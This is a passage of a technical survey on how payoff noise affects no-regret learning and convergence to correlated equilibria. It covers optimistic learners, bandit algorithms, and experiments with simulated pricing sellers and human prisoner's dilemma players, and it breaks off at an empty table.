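The opponents in the lower-bound proofs follow scripts designed to make the learner regret its choices. When all the players are learning, each adjusts its probabilities a little every round, so the payoffs the others face change slowly, and a player can predict the next payoffs from the last ones. With exact feedback, players who use such predictions approach a CE at a rate close to 1/T instead of 1/√T. After a million rounds, their average regret is about 0.00001 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Noisy payoffs remove this advantage in the worst case, although some of it survives in zero-sum games.

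### Predicting the next payoffs

Let $p_i^t$ be player i's probabilities over its actions in round t, and let $v_i^t(a)$ be the average payoff of action a against the other players' probabilities in that round. In the results without noise, the player sees the whole vector $v_i^t$ after each round. Exponential weights has an optimistic version that counts the latest payoff twice, because it uses that payoff as its guess for the coming round:

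$$p_i^{t+1}(a) = \frac{p_i^t(a)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[2v_i^t(a) - v_i^{t-1}(a)]\big)}{\sum_{b} p_i^t(b)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[2v_i^t(b) - v_i^{t-1}(b)]\big)}.$$

The learning rate is η. The rule adds $v_i^t$ to the record, adds it again as a prediction, and subtracts $v_i^{t-1}$, the previous round's prediction.

Suppose that in Chicken the opponent's probability of Swerving rises from 0.60 to 0.62. The expected payoff of Dare then rises from 0.420 to 0.434, and that of Swerve from 0.440 to 0.448. Ordinary exponential weights multiplies the odds of Dare against Swerve by exp(−0.014η), since Dare's expected payoff is now 0.014 lower. The optimistic rule multiplies them by exp(−0.008η), because the gap has narrowed from 0.020 to 0.014 and the rule extrapolates that change to a gap of 0.008.

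*Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning in General Games* (2021) proved that if all M players use this rule, each has external regret of order M log⁴T in any normal-form game. Their play therefore approaches a CCE at a rate of nearly 1/T. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to CE, for which the best previous rate was $T^{-3/4}$. One of its learners has swap regret of order MN log N log⁴T.

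### Why the regrets stay small

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with O(log T) Swap Regret in Multiplayer Games*, reduced the dependence on T to a single logarithm with a simpler proof. They keep Blum and Mansour's N copies but give each copy a different optimistic rule. Copy c proposes the distribution q that maximises

$$\eta \sum_a q(a)\,\big[\text{total payoff of } a \text{ so far} + \text{last payoff of } a\big] + \sum_a \log q(a),$$

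where the payoffs are those passed to that copy. The logarithms keep every probability away from zero. This makes the proposals, and hence the player's own distribution, change only by a small proportion from round to round.

Whatever payoffs the player faces, its swap regret is at most

$$\frac{2N^2\log T}{\eta} + 4\eta\sum_{t}\max_a\big|v_i^t(a) - v_i^{t-1}(a)\big|^2 - \frac{1}{2048\,N\eta}\sum_t \big\|p_i^t - p_i^{t-1}\big\|_1^2,$$

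where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities. The middle term contains the prediction errors. The last term is negative and grows with the player's own movement.

The payoffs of player i can change only if the others change their probabilities, so for payoffs between −1 and 1

$$\big|v_i^t(a) - v_i^{t-1}(a)\big| \le \sum_{j \ne i}\big\|p_j^t - p_j^{t-1}\big\|_1.$$

When the regret bounds of all the players are added, each player's squared movement has a positive coefficient of at most 4η(M − 1)², from the other players' prediction errors, and a negative coefficient of −1/(2048Nη), from the player's own bound. With η = 1/(128(M − 1)√N), the negative coefficient is at least twice as large in magnitude, so the total regret is at most a term of order log T minus a multiple of the total squared movement.

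Swap regret is never negative, because "always obey" is a swap function. The total squared movement is therefore at most 8192MN³ log T. Substituting this into the bound for one player gives a swap regret of order MN^(5/2) log T. The argument fails for external regret, which can be negative, because one player's negative regret could cancel another's large regret in the sum.

In Chicken the bound is about 4,300 log T, while a standard full-information learner has swap regret of at most about 2.4√T against any opponent. The constants are large enough that the new bound is smaller only after about 1.5 billion rounds. Anagnostides and colleagues did not try to optimise them, so the real advantage may come much earlier.

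Deterministic learning rules cannot converge faster than 1/T, even in zero-sum games. Tsuchiya (2026) showed in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* that for any pair of deterministic rules, there is a game with N actions per player in which at least one player's external regret is at least (log₂ N)/24 once T reaches log₂ N. Swap regret is at least as large as external regret, so the same limit applies to CE.

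The learners in these results get more feedback than a player in an ordinary repeated game, even when the payoffs are fixed. A driver sees only whether the opponent Dared or Swerved, not the 62 per cent probability of Swerving. A program that simulates all the players can compute the exact average payoffs, but commuters and sellers cannot.

### What noise does to the prediction

Suppose a player sees, after each round, a noisy result for every action, $\tilde v_i^t = v_i^t + \xi_i^t$, where the noise $\xi_i^t$ averages zero and is independent from round to round. The prediction error becomes

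$$\tilde v_i^t - \tilde v_i^{t-1} = \big(v_i^t - v_i^{t-1}\big) + \big(\xi_i^t - \xi_i^{t-1}\big).$$

Only the first bracket shrinks as the opponents change their strategies less. In the Chicken example, the average payoff of Daring changed by 0.014, and the square of that change is about 0.0002. If the driver sees wins and losses instead of average payoffs, the squared difference between two successive results averages 0.49, about 2,500 times as much.

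With noise, the proof fails at the inequality that bounds payoff changes by the opponents' movement. Even if the opponents do not move, each round has an error of about 0.49, and the movement terms that would cancel it are zero. The sum of squared errors then grows in proportion to T, so the player has to lower its learning rate η. Balancing the first two terms of the bound gives η of order N√(log T/T) and a swap regret of order N√(T log T). Anagnostides and colleagues have a player switch to a cautious learner if its payoffs vary more than the theory allows. This safeguard is meant for opponents who do not cooperate, but steady noise would eventually trigger it too.

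The players could also hold their probabilities fixed for blocks of K rounds and average the results in each block, which reduces the squared noise to about 1/K. Leaving out the numbers of players and actions, the average regret would then be of order

$$\frac{K\log T}{T} + \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{\sqrt T}.$$

The best K is about √T, and the rate is again 1/√T up to a logarithmic factor. No learning rule can do better in every noisy game, because finding an action that is better by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds, even for players who see noisy payoffs for all their actions.

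### Separate step sizes

Noise can do worse than slow an optimistic method down. *No-Regret Learning in Games with Noisy Feedback* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos et al., 2023) studies a game in which one player picks a number θ to make θφ small and the other picks φ to make it large. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. In each round, the players face either 3θφ or −θφ, each with probability 1/2, so the average is still θφ. Each player sees the derivative of the drawn function with respect to its own variable.

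The optimistic gradient method keeps a base point for each player and works in two steps:

1. The player moves from the base point along the last slope it saw, with step size γ, and plays the resulting number.
2. It sees the new slope and moves the base point along it, with step size η.

The standard method sets γ = η. Hsieh and colleagues found that its play diverges in this game with both constant and decreasing step sizes, and that the swings in regret grow at least linearly in T.

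A short calculation explains this. The observed slope is the average slope times a random factor s, which is 3 or −1 and has mean 1 and variance σ² = 4. For small steps, the expected squared distance of the base point from the equilibrium is multiplied in each round by about

$$1 - 2\gamma\eta + (1 + \sigma^2)\,\eta^2.$$

The update in step 2 moves the players around the equilibrium instead of towards it, and any sideways step of finite length takes them slightly further out, which gives the last term. The look-ahead in step 1 gives the negative term. Without noise and with γ = η, the factor is 1 − η², so play spirals inwards. With the noise, it is 1 + 3η², and play spirals outwards. If γ = 10η, it is 1 − 15η², and play converges again. Hsieh and colleagues also found that a look-ahead step ten times larger stabilised the regret.

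The noise in this example is multiplicative, meaning that it scales with the true slope and vanishes at the equilibrium. Hsieh and colleagues proved that with separate step sizes, the regret then stays below a constant for all T. Additive noise has the same size everywhere, so it keeps pushing the players away from the equilibrium even after they reach it. They then have to shrink both step sizes, γ like $t^{-1/4}$ and η like $t^{-1/2}$, and the regret is of order √T. Win-or-lose payoffs are closer to additive noise, because a driver who wins 60 per cent of the time gets results with a standard deviation of 0.49 however settled the play is.

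A large look-ahead also weakens the guarantee against opponents who don't use the same method. If γ shrinks like $t^{-1/4}$, the guarantee against an arbitrary opponent is only of order $T^{3/4}$.

These theorems cover games in which players choose unbounded numbers or vectors and the slopes, taken together, never point away from equilibrium. This includes the unbounded version of a two-player zero-sum game, but not normal-form games in general. Hsieh and colleagues leave open whether the techniques that work for general games with exact feedback also work with noise.

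### Errors in some rounds and errors in every round

Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, do cover normal-form games with any number of players, and they bound swap regret, so their results apply to CE. They ask what happens when players sometimes depart from the learning rule or see wrong payoffs. Two totals measure this for each player i:

- $\hat C_i$ adds up, over all rounds, how far the player's probabilities were from those the rule recommended.
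- $\tilde C_i$ adds up the largest error in its payoff vector in each round.

Their learner uses Blum and Mansour's construction with a learning rate that falls for each copy as the payoffs passed to it fluctuate. Leaving out the numbers of players and actions, the swap regret on the true average payoffs is at most of order

$$\log T + \min\Big\{\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j (\hat C_j + \tilde C_j)\,\log T},\ \sqrt{T\log T}\Big\} + \hat C_i + \tilde C_i.$$

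A player's regret bound grows linearly with its own departures from the rule, but only with the square root of other players' departures. If one driver ignores the rule completely in 100 of a million rounds, $\hat C$ can be as large as 200. With constants set to 1, this adds about 250 to that driver's regret bound and about 53 to the other driver's. The bound against an arbitrary opponent is about 3,700.

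With payoff noise in every round, $\tilde C_i$ grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. For example, if a driver's opponent always Swerves and the driver sees a separate win or loss for each of its two actions, the larger of the two errors averages about 0.55. After 1,000 rounds, $\tilde C_i$ is about 550. The bound includes twice this total, or about 1,100, but with payoffs between 0 and 1, regret over 1,000 rounds cannot exceed 1,000.

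The bound is so weak because it allows every error to push in the same direction, and Tsuchiya and colleagues point out that their errors differ from zero-mean noise. They also bound the regret on the payoffs the player observed. In that bound, the player's own payoff errors appear only under a square root, and the total is at most of order N√(T log T) if the player follows the rule. For zero-mean noise, Brown's martingale argument turns this into a bound on mean-payoff regret, adding a term of order √(TN log N). Players who see a noisy payoff vector every round and follow this rule therefore reach a CE at a rate of about 1/√T, and the learning rate adjusts to the noise without anyone having to measure it.

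### Noisy bandit feedback in zero-sum games

A game with clear gaps between good and bad actions may allow faster learning than the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two players who see only their own noisy payoffs, but only in zero-sum games.

Both players use Tsallis-INF, a bandit algorithm by Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin. Let $\hat L^t(a)$ be the estimated total loss of action a before round t, from the usual importance-weighted estimates. The algorithm plays a with probability

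$$p^t(a) = \frac{1}{\eta_t^2\,\big(\hat L^t(a) + \lambda_t\big)^2}, \qquad \eta_t = \frac{1}{2\sqrt t},$$

where $\lambda_t$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability thus falls with the square of its loss, instead of exponentially. If an action is worse than the best one by Δ in every round, its probability is about 4/(Δ²t). Playing it costs Δ each time, so the expected cost in round t is about 4/(Δt), which adds up to (4/Δ) log T.

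This calculation assumes an opponent who doesn't change, but here the opponent is also learning. Suppose the game's only equilibrium is pure, with row i* and column j*, and let $A_{ij}$ be the row player's average payoff. Define the gaps

$$\Delta(i) = A_{i^*j^*} - A_{ij^*}, \qquad \Delta'(j) = A_{i^*j} - A_{i^*j^*}.$$

Add the row player's regret for not always playing i* to the column player's regret for not always playing j*. In a zero-sum game the payoffs they actually received cancel, which leaves

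$$R = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[\sum_i \Delta(i)\,x^t(i) + \sum_j \Delta'(j)\,y^t(j)\Big],$$

where $x^t$ and $y^t$ are the two players' probabilities. The analysis of Tsallis-INF also gives an upper bound,

$$R \le 19\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T \frac{1}{\sqrt t}\Big[\sum_{i \ne i^*}\sqrt{x^t(i)} + \sum_{j \ne j^*}\sqrt{y^t(j)}\Big].$$

For any gap Δ and probability x, $19\sqrt{x/t}$ is at most Δx/2 + 361/(2Δt). Applying this to every term gives R ≤ R/2 + (361/2)(1 + log T)W, where W is the sum of 1/Δ over all the non-equilibrium actions of both players, so R ≤ 361(1 + log T)W. Each player's regret against any action has the same kind of upper bound, so it is also at most of order log T.

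If each player has ten actions and every gap is 0.2, W is 90. With the constants in the proof, this bound is then smaller than the general √T bound only after about 160 million rounds, though Ito and colleagues note that a finer analysis would reduce those constants. They also show that no algorithm that performs well in all games can improve on the order W log T, even if one program controls both players.

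If the equilibrium is mixed, the regret is of order √(T(k − 2)) plus a term in log T, where k is the number of actions that the two players use between them in the equilibrium that uses the most actions. If each player has 1,000 actions and uses two of them in that equilibrium, then k = 4 and √(2T) replaces √(1000T), a reduction by a factor of about 22. Average regret still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T.

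Low external regret is enough to reach a CE here, because in zero-sum games it makes the players' average strategies an approximate Nash equilibrium. This guarantee holds on average over reruns of the learners, not for a single run. When the only equilibrium is pure, Ito and colleagues also prove that the players' current strategies converge to it, and that the gain available from deviating in round t falls about as fast as 1/√t.

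In Chicken, one driver's payoff is not the other's loss, so the cancellation step in the proof fails. Ito and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that nobody had explored the extension to general-sum games with several players.

### Seeing the opponent's move

A player who faces an arbitrary opponent cannot keep external regret below order √T with bandit feedback. Researchers have therefore turned to weaker measures. Nash regret compares a player's earnings with V, the value of the zero-sum game, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees against anyone:

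$$\text{Nash regret} = TV - \mathbb{E}\,[\text{total payoff}].$$

How fast it grows depends on whether the player sees the opponent's action. The reason can be seen in the earlier formula for the row player's average payoff in a 2 × 2 game with a mixed equilibrium, V + 𝒟(x − x*)(y − y*). A player who has to estimate x* will be slightly off, and an opponent who knows the game can choose y on the side of y* that makes the second term negative. If the error is about 1/√T, the loss over T rounds is about √T.

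If the player sees the opponent's actions, it can notice that y stays on one side of y* and move x across x*, which makes the product positive. The opponent must then return to y*, where errors in x do not lower the player's payoff, or keep giving the player more than V. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for zero-sum games of any size. The algorithm assumes the maximum payoff for every cell it has rarely seen, builds a reference strategy near the estimated equilibrium, and shifts its probabilities after each of the opponent's moves. In larger games the opponent can avoid playing some columns for a long time, so the algorithm adjusts more cautiously for columns it has seen less often. Its Nash regret is at most C log²T, where the constant C depends on the game.

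Nash regret of order √T is unavoidable when the learner cannot see the opponent's action. Zhang reports that this lower bound holds even over a fixed, finite set of 2 × 2 games, so it does not depend on choosing harder games as T grows.

Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, found an exception for games with a strict pure equilibrium, in which any player who switches alone does strictly worse. In these games, Tsallis-INF has Nash regret of order log T against any opponent, even if it never sees the opponent's actions. An opponent can mislead the learner only by playing something other than its equilibrium action, and whenever it does, the learner's equilibrium action gives the learner more than V.

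The table shows how each kind of regret grows with T. The log T and log²T bounds contain constants that depend on the game.

| What a player sees | Games | Opponents | Measure | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average payoff of every action | All normal-form games | Same rule | Swap regret | log T |
| Own noisy payoff | All normal-form games | Arbitrary | Swap regret | √T |
| Own noisy payoff | Zero-sum only | Same rule | External regret | √T, or log T if the only equilibrium is pure |
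| Own noisy payoff | Zero-sum only | Arbitrary | Nash regret | √T, or log T with a strict pure equilibrium |
| Own noisy payoff and the opponent's action | Zero-sum only | Arbitrary | Nash regret | log²T |

Low Nash regret for both players does not guarantee a CE. Take the zero-sum matrix 1, 0; 0, 1, whose value is 0.5. Suppose the row player always plays the top row and the column player alternates between left and right. The row player averages 0.5, so neither player has any Nash regret. But the column player would have improved its average payoff by 0.5 if it had played right whenever it played left. The fast rates against arbitrary opponents therefore only ensure that a player earns close to the value of the game, which can happen even when play is far from equilibrium.

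### What survives any amount of noise

Some features of long-run play do not depend on the noise level. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) studies players who keep a running total of each action's noisy payoffs and give higher probabilities to actions with higher totals. Time is continuous, and players see a noisy payoff for every action, not just the one they played. The results hold for all normal-form games, not only zero-sum ones.

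The probability of playing a dominated action, one whose expected payoff is always lower than some alternative's, goes to zero however large the noise is. Suppose one action's expected payoff is 0.1 lower than another's whatever the opponents do, and each observed payoff has a standard deviation of 0.5. The better action's lead in total payoff grows with t, while the noise in that lead grows with √t, so after 1,000 rounds the lead averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 22. With exponential weights and a learning rate of 0.1, a lead of 100 makes the odds of playing the worse action about 1 to 22,000. No CE uses a dominated action either.

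A large constant learning rate eliminates dominated actions faster, but to keep regret low under noise, the rate has to fall like 1/√t, which gives a regret of order √(t log log t). In the example, a rate of 1/√t would leave the odds of the worse action at about 1 to 24 after 1,000 rounds. Bravo and Mertikopoulos note that this conflict appears only with noise, since players with exact payoffs can use a constant rate for both purposes.

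Strict equilibria remain stable too. Players who start close enough to one stay close and converge to it with high probability, at any noise level. Conversely, if the players' mixed strategies have a positive probability of converging to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, learners with noisy payoffs can settle on either equilibrium in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves. They cannot settle on the CE that gives each driver 0.5, because no pair of independent mixed strategies produces it. It could arise only as the average of play that keeps changing.

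## Experiments with simulated learners and with people

Payoff noise leaves the set of correlated equilibria unchanged, and players with low swap regret reach one of them at any noise level. Yet in experiments, noise often changes what players end up doing. Two simulated sellers charge close to the monopoly price when their profits have almost no noise, and close to the competitive price when their profits are very noisy. People who win prizes at random take about nine times as long to stop cooperating as people who get the average prize every time.

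These results do not test the theorems directly, because none of the simulated learners has a swap-regret guarantee and none of the researchers measured how far play was from a CE. For several of the games, though, one can use the published payoffs to calculate this distance.

### Rock-paper-scissors with noisy scores

O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, had learning programs play rock-paper-scissors for 1,000 rounds and averaged the results over 100 runs. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, so the noise was as large as the difference between a win and a draw. Both players saw each other's moves, which allowed three of the programs to estimate the table of average scores:

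- UCB ("upper confidence bound") adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimated entry and plays an equilibrium strategy of the resulting optimistic table.
- K-learning is a Bayesian method that is optimistic in a similar way.
- Thompson sampling draws a random table that fits the data so far and plays an equilibrium strategy of that table.

The fourth program, Exp3, uses exponential weights with importance-weighted estimates and ignores the opponent's moves.

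When each program played against a copy of itself, UCB and K-learning moved fairly quickly towards the equilibrium, which is to play each move a third of the time. Thompson sampling also did well. Two copies of Exp3 circled the equilibrium, taking turns to win, and came no closer to it. UCB and K-learning beat Exp3 in direct matches.

Exp3's guarantee doesn't rule out this behaviour, since in a zero-sum game it covers only the players' average strategies. O'Donoghue and colleagues measured the strategies in each round, so two players who alternately win and lose score badly even if their averages are exactly right. They used the same amount of noise in every run, so the experiment can't show how much of Exp3's poor performance came from the noise.

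They also describe a game in which Thompson sampling fails. The learner picks a column, and the table lists its payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | r | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 |

The learner starts out thinking r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. In fact r is 1, and the opponent, who knows this, always plays Bottom. In half the rounds the learner draws r = 1 and plays Left. In the other half it draws r = −1, for which the best strategy is a coin toss between the columns. It therefore plays Right in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time. Only the top left cell would reveal r, and the opponent never plays Top, so the learner never learns r and keeps playing this way. Replacing Right with Left would gain 0.25 per round, so the record is not an ε-CE for any ε below 0.25. A cruder learner that ignored the table and averaged its own payoffs would soon find that Left is better.

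UCB and K-learning can also stay far from a CE, but for a different reason. These optimistic algorithms are designed only for low Nash regret, which does not ensure a CE. Suppose the opponent plays rock and paper 20 per cent of the time each and scissors 60 per cent. O'Donoghue and colleagues explain that UCB and K-learning will still learn to play each move a third of the time, which earns nothing on average. Exp3 learns to always play rock, which earns an average of 0.4 per round.

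Another simulation compared K-learning with an ordinary bandit version of UCB, which ignores the opponent. The learner had ten actions in a random game, and its opponent had five and changed strategy every 50 rounds. K-learning averaged 0.94 per round and got a negative payoff in 0.7 per cent of rounds, while UCB averaged 1.27 but got a negative payoff in 14 per cent. Against an opponent who always chose the best reply, K-learning averaged 0.42 per round and UCB lost 1.71.

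### Optimistic learners in the climbing game

In the climbing game, two players have three actions each and always receive the same payoff. They want the same outcome, but it is hard to find because neither sees the other's actions. The table lists the average payoffs in the noisiest version of the game, with the two equally likely payoffs that make up each average in brackets.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
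| a | 11 (12 or 10) | −30 (5 or −65) | 0 (8 or −8) |
| b | −30 (5 or −65) | 7 (14 or 0) | 6 (12 or 0) |
| c | 0 (8 or −8) | 6 (12 or 0) | 5 (10 or 0) |

These are the payoffs in Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat's *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*. There are two milder versions, one with fixed payoffs and one in which only the payoff at (b, b) is random. In both, the payoff at (c, b) is 0 instead of 6, which does not change the equilibria discussed below.

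The best outcome is (a, a). But a player whose partner chooses at random averages −6.3 with a and 3.7 with c, so c looks better early on. Once both players use c, each does slightly better by moving to b, and from (b, b) neither wants to move to a alone. In the fixed version, two players using Q-learning, which here means keeping a running average of the payoffs from each action, reached (a, a) in only 12 per cent of 500 trials of 5,000 rounds each.

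Several methods try to help by being optimistic. Distributed Q-learning remembers only the best payoff that each action has ever given, on the theory that the bad ones were the partner's fault. Hysteretic Q-learning gives low payoffs less weight. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a rule, known as FMQ, that adds a bonus to each action's average:

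$$E(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot F(a) \cdot R_{\max}(a),$$

where Q(a) is the average payoff, R_max(a) is the best payoff so far, F(a) is how often the action has given that payoff, and c is a weight. They reported that players using it almost always found the best joint action even when failures to coordinate were expensive. In *Learning to Coordinate Using Commitment Sequences in Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2005), they wrote that the method had failed when all payoffs were random.

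Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, ran these methods 10,000 times for 15,000 rounds each. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at (a, a).

| Learner | Treatment of low payoffs | Fixed payoffs | One random cell | All cells random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Averages them in | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| Distributed Q-learning | Ignores them | 100 | 28 | 39 |
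| Hysteretic Q-learning | Gives them less weight | 100 | 75 | 26 |
| FMQ | Adds a bonus for frequent high payoffs | 100 | 99 | 39 |
| Lenient learning | Ignores them at first, then averages them in | 100 | 99 | 90 |

Plain Q-learning, which responds to averages, did about equally badly at all three noise levels. Noise hurt the learners that had improved on Q-learning by being optimistic. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2018) also note that random rewards can mislead hysteretic learners.

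FMQ's failure follows from its formula. Suppose the partner always matches the player's action and c is 10. With one random cell, a always gives 11, so its score is 11 + 10 × 1 × 11 = 121. Action b gives its maximum of 14 half the time, so its score is 7 + 10 × ½ × 14 = 77, and the player prefers a. When every cell is random, a gives its maximum of 12 only half the time, so its score falls to 11 + 10 × ½ × 12 = 71, and the player prefers b. Matignon and colleagues changed the formula to a weighted average of Q(a) and R_max(a), with weights 1 − F(a) and F(a). In the fully random game, a then scores 11.5 and b scores 10.5, so the player correctly prefers a. In their own test with 5,000 rounds, the change raised the success rate in that game from 21 to 35 per cent.

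Lenient learning (Panait, Sullivan and Luke, 2013) is more successful because its optimism wears off. With Wei and Luke's settings for the fully random game, a player ignores a below-average payoff 99.8 per cent of the time at first, 74 per cent after 1,000 uses of the action, and almost never after 2,000. The early optimism protects action a while the partner is still exploring, and the later averaging corrects for lucky payoffs. However, Wei and Luke tuned each method separately for each game, which players could not do if they didn't know which game they were in.

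A run counted as a "failure" in these experiments may still have reached a CE. Both players always choosing b is an exact equilibrium, since a player who switches alone to a or c lowers their payoff from 7 to −30 or 6. Both always choosing c is not an equilibrium, but a player would gain only 1 by switching alone, in a game whose payoffs range from −65 to 14. The published success rates do not distinguish runs that ended in b from runs that ended in c.

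### Sellers who set prices by algorithm

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers who choose among 91 prices from $0.10 to $1.00. A seller's average sales are 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, and it costs nothing to produce. Each seller sees only its own profit plus noise, and uses a version of UCB that treats the market as if it had no competitor. The basic rule gives each price a score, and the seller charges the price with the highest:

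$$\text{score} = \text{average profit at this price} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where t is the current period and n is how often the seller has tried the price. The second term encourages the seller to try prices it has rarely used.

If the sellers could agree on a price, they would both charge $0.80. In equilibrium both charge $0.40, and this is also the only CE. A seller's best price is $0.267 plus a third of the rival's average price. If the rival charges between $0.10 and $1.00, prices outside the range $0.30 to $0.60 are therefore always worse than the nearer end of that range. Each seller can rule out these prices for the rival too, which narrows the range to about $0.37 to $0.47, and a few more steps leave only $0.40. No CE recommends a price that this process eliminates.

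Each simulation ran for two million periods, with 500 runs at each of seven noise levels. The table gives the median price over the last 1,000 periods. The last column shows how much a seller would gain per period, calculated from the demand formula, by switching to its best price if both sellers were charging the median. For comparison, each seller's profit at $0.40 is 0.144.

| Noise in each period's profit | Median price | Runs with prices within one cent | Gain from switching |
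|---|---|---|---|
| up to ±10 | $0.47 | 3% | 0.002 |
| up to ±5 | $0.45 | 4% | 0.001 |
| up to ±2.5 | $0.48 | 7% | 0.003 |
| up to ±1 | $0.64 | 25% | 0.023 |
| up to ±0.4 | $0.70 | 54% | 0.036 |
| up to ±0.2 | $0.74 | 64% | 0.046 |
| up to ±0.1 | $0.75 | 69% | 0.049 |

So the noisiest markets end up nearest to the CE. Hansen and colleagues explain this with a simpler market that has only two prices. With $0.80 and $0.40, the demand formula gives these profits for the row seller:

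| | Rival charges $0.80 | Rival charges $0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $0.80 | 0.192 | 0 |
| Charge $0.40 | 0.240 | 0.144 |

The low price is better whatever the rival does. But without noise, each seller tries both prices in the first two periods, and from then on the two programs have identical records and make identical choices. Each seller therefore charges $0.40 only when its rival does, and over time it earns about 0.144 at the low price and 0.192 at the high one. It never learns that it could earn 0.240 by undercutting a rival who stays at $0.80. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods with the low price then goes to zero. Noise makes the sellers' early records differ, so they try prices at different times and learn how much they can earn by undercutting.

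This is consistent with the theorems about swap regret, because UCB randomises only to break ties and so has no swap-regret guarantee. Each seller's regret at $0.80 is 0.064 per period, a third of its profit, and never shrinks. Two sellers whose average swap regret went to zero would end up at $0.40, with or without noise.

Random choices by the sellers can have the same effect as random profits. Hansen and colleagues also tried sellers that pick a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise charge the price with the best average profit so far. These sellers don't have a swap-regret guarantee either, but their median price was $0.41 or $0.42 at every noise level. According to *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), bandit learners that keep randomising do not collude, but adding a little randomness to UCB, for example in how it breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent collusion.

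Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the prices of 830 products on Amazon. They used variation in the number of new reviews per day as a stand-in for noise in demand. For the products with the least variation, the top two sellers' prices tended to move together more, and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The researchers do not conclude that algorithms caused this, since they could not observe the sellers' algorithms, costs or demand.

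The simulation results for the noisiest markets are also in some doubt. Even a single seller who set both prices reached a median of only $0.66 there, instead of $0.80, so two million periods were too few to find the best price reliably.

### People who win or lose

In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth paid people to play a prisoner's dilemma with either fixed or random payoffs. The table gives the row player's payoff in cents.

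| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 17.5 | 7.5 |

In the fixed condition, players received these amounts. In the random condition, the numbers were percentage chances of winning $1, so the mean game was the same. All participants saw the table and, after every round, learned what the other player had done, so they had much more information than a bandit learner does. A third group received fixed payoffs but also saw the results of the lotteries, which didn't affect their earnings, to test whether this extra information was enough to change behaviour.

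In the first experiment, 172 people played 200 rounds, with a new partner each round. Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent in all groups, but this took 20 rounds with fixed payoffs and 180 with random ones. The group that saw irrelevant lotteries behaved like the group with fixed payoffs.

Defecting pays 7 cents more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A player who replaced every cooperation with defection would therefore gain, on average, 7 cents times their rate of cooperation, and no other swap gains more. At a cooperation rate of 10 per cent, the average gain is 0.7 cents. By this measure, both groups approached the game's only CE, in which both players always defect, and noise slowed them down.

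In the second experiment, 198 people played 20 games of ten rounds each, with the same partner throughout each game. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperated in the first and last rounds of the first and last games.

| Payoffs | Round 1, first game | Round 1, last game | Round 10, first game | Round 10, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 61 | 93 | 22 | 7 |
| Fixed, with irrelevant lotteries | 61 | 92 | 26 | 4 |
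| Random | 40 | 48 | 40 | 10 |

With fixed payoffs, people learned to cooperate early in a game and defect at the end, but with random payoffs they hardly learned to cooperate at all. Noise therefore lowered cooperation in this experiment, whereas it had raised it in the first. Bereby-Meyer and Roth argue that risk aversion cannot explain both results, since a dislike of uncertain rewards should have moved cooperation in the same direction each time. They propose instead that noise slows learning, whatever people are learning. Erev and Roth likewise take the experiment to show that factors affecting the speed of learning can greatly change how much people cooperate.

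The participants' reactions to luck are consistent with this. After both players had cooperated, participants in the random condition cooperated again 83 per cent of the time if they had won the lottery and 68 per cent if they had lost it, compared with 87 and 85 per cent in the group with irrelevant lotteries. A small effect on each player becomes a large one for the pair, because both must cooperate. Cooperators lose nearly 90 per cent of their lotteries, so if the two players decided independently, a pair that had just cooperated would do so again about 48 per cent of the time with random payoffs and 73 per cent with irrelevant lotteries.

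The second experiment has weaknesses. People in the random condition cooperated less in the first round, before they had learned anything. Only three groups played with random payoffs, and one started at 27 per cent cooperation. Bereby-Meyer and Roth reply that even a random-payoff group that started at 50 per cent showed no learning, while fixed-payoff groups that started at the same level did.

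Regret is also a poor measure of play in the second experiment. If one treats each round as a separate game, the people with random payoffs were closer to a CE in the first round because they cooperated less, even though cooperation would have earned both players more. Regret calculated this way doesn't account for the chance that a partner will answer defection with defection. One could instead treat the ten rounds as a single normal-form game, in which an action is a complete plan for responding to the partner. But each player then has about 10³⁰⁸ actions, and the participants played this game only 20 times.

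### How much the theorems would have guaranteed

If the players in these experiments had used Ito's learner, their average swap regret would be at most N/√T times the range of the payoffs, taking the constant in the bound to be 1. The table compares this bound with the regret of an outcome that is not an equilibrium, in the units of each game's payoffs.

| Game | Rounds | Bound on average swap regret | Outcome that is not an equilibrium | Its swap regret |
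|---|---|---|---|---|
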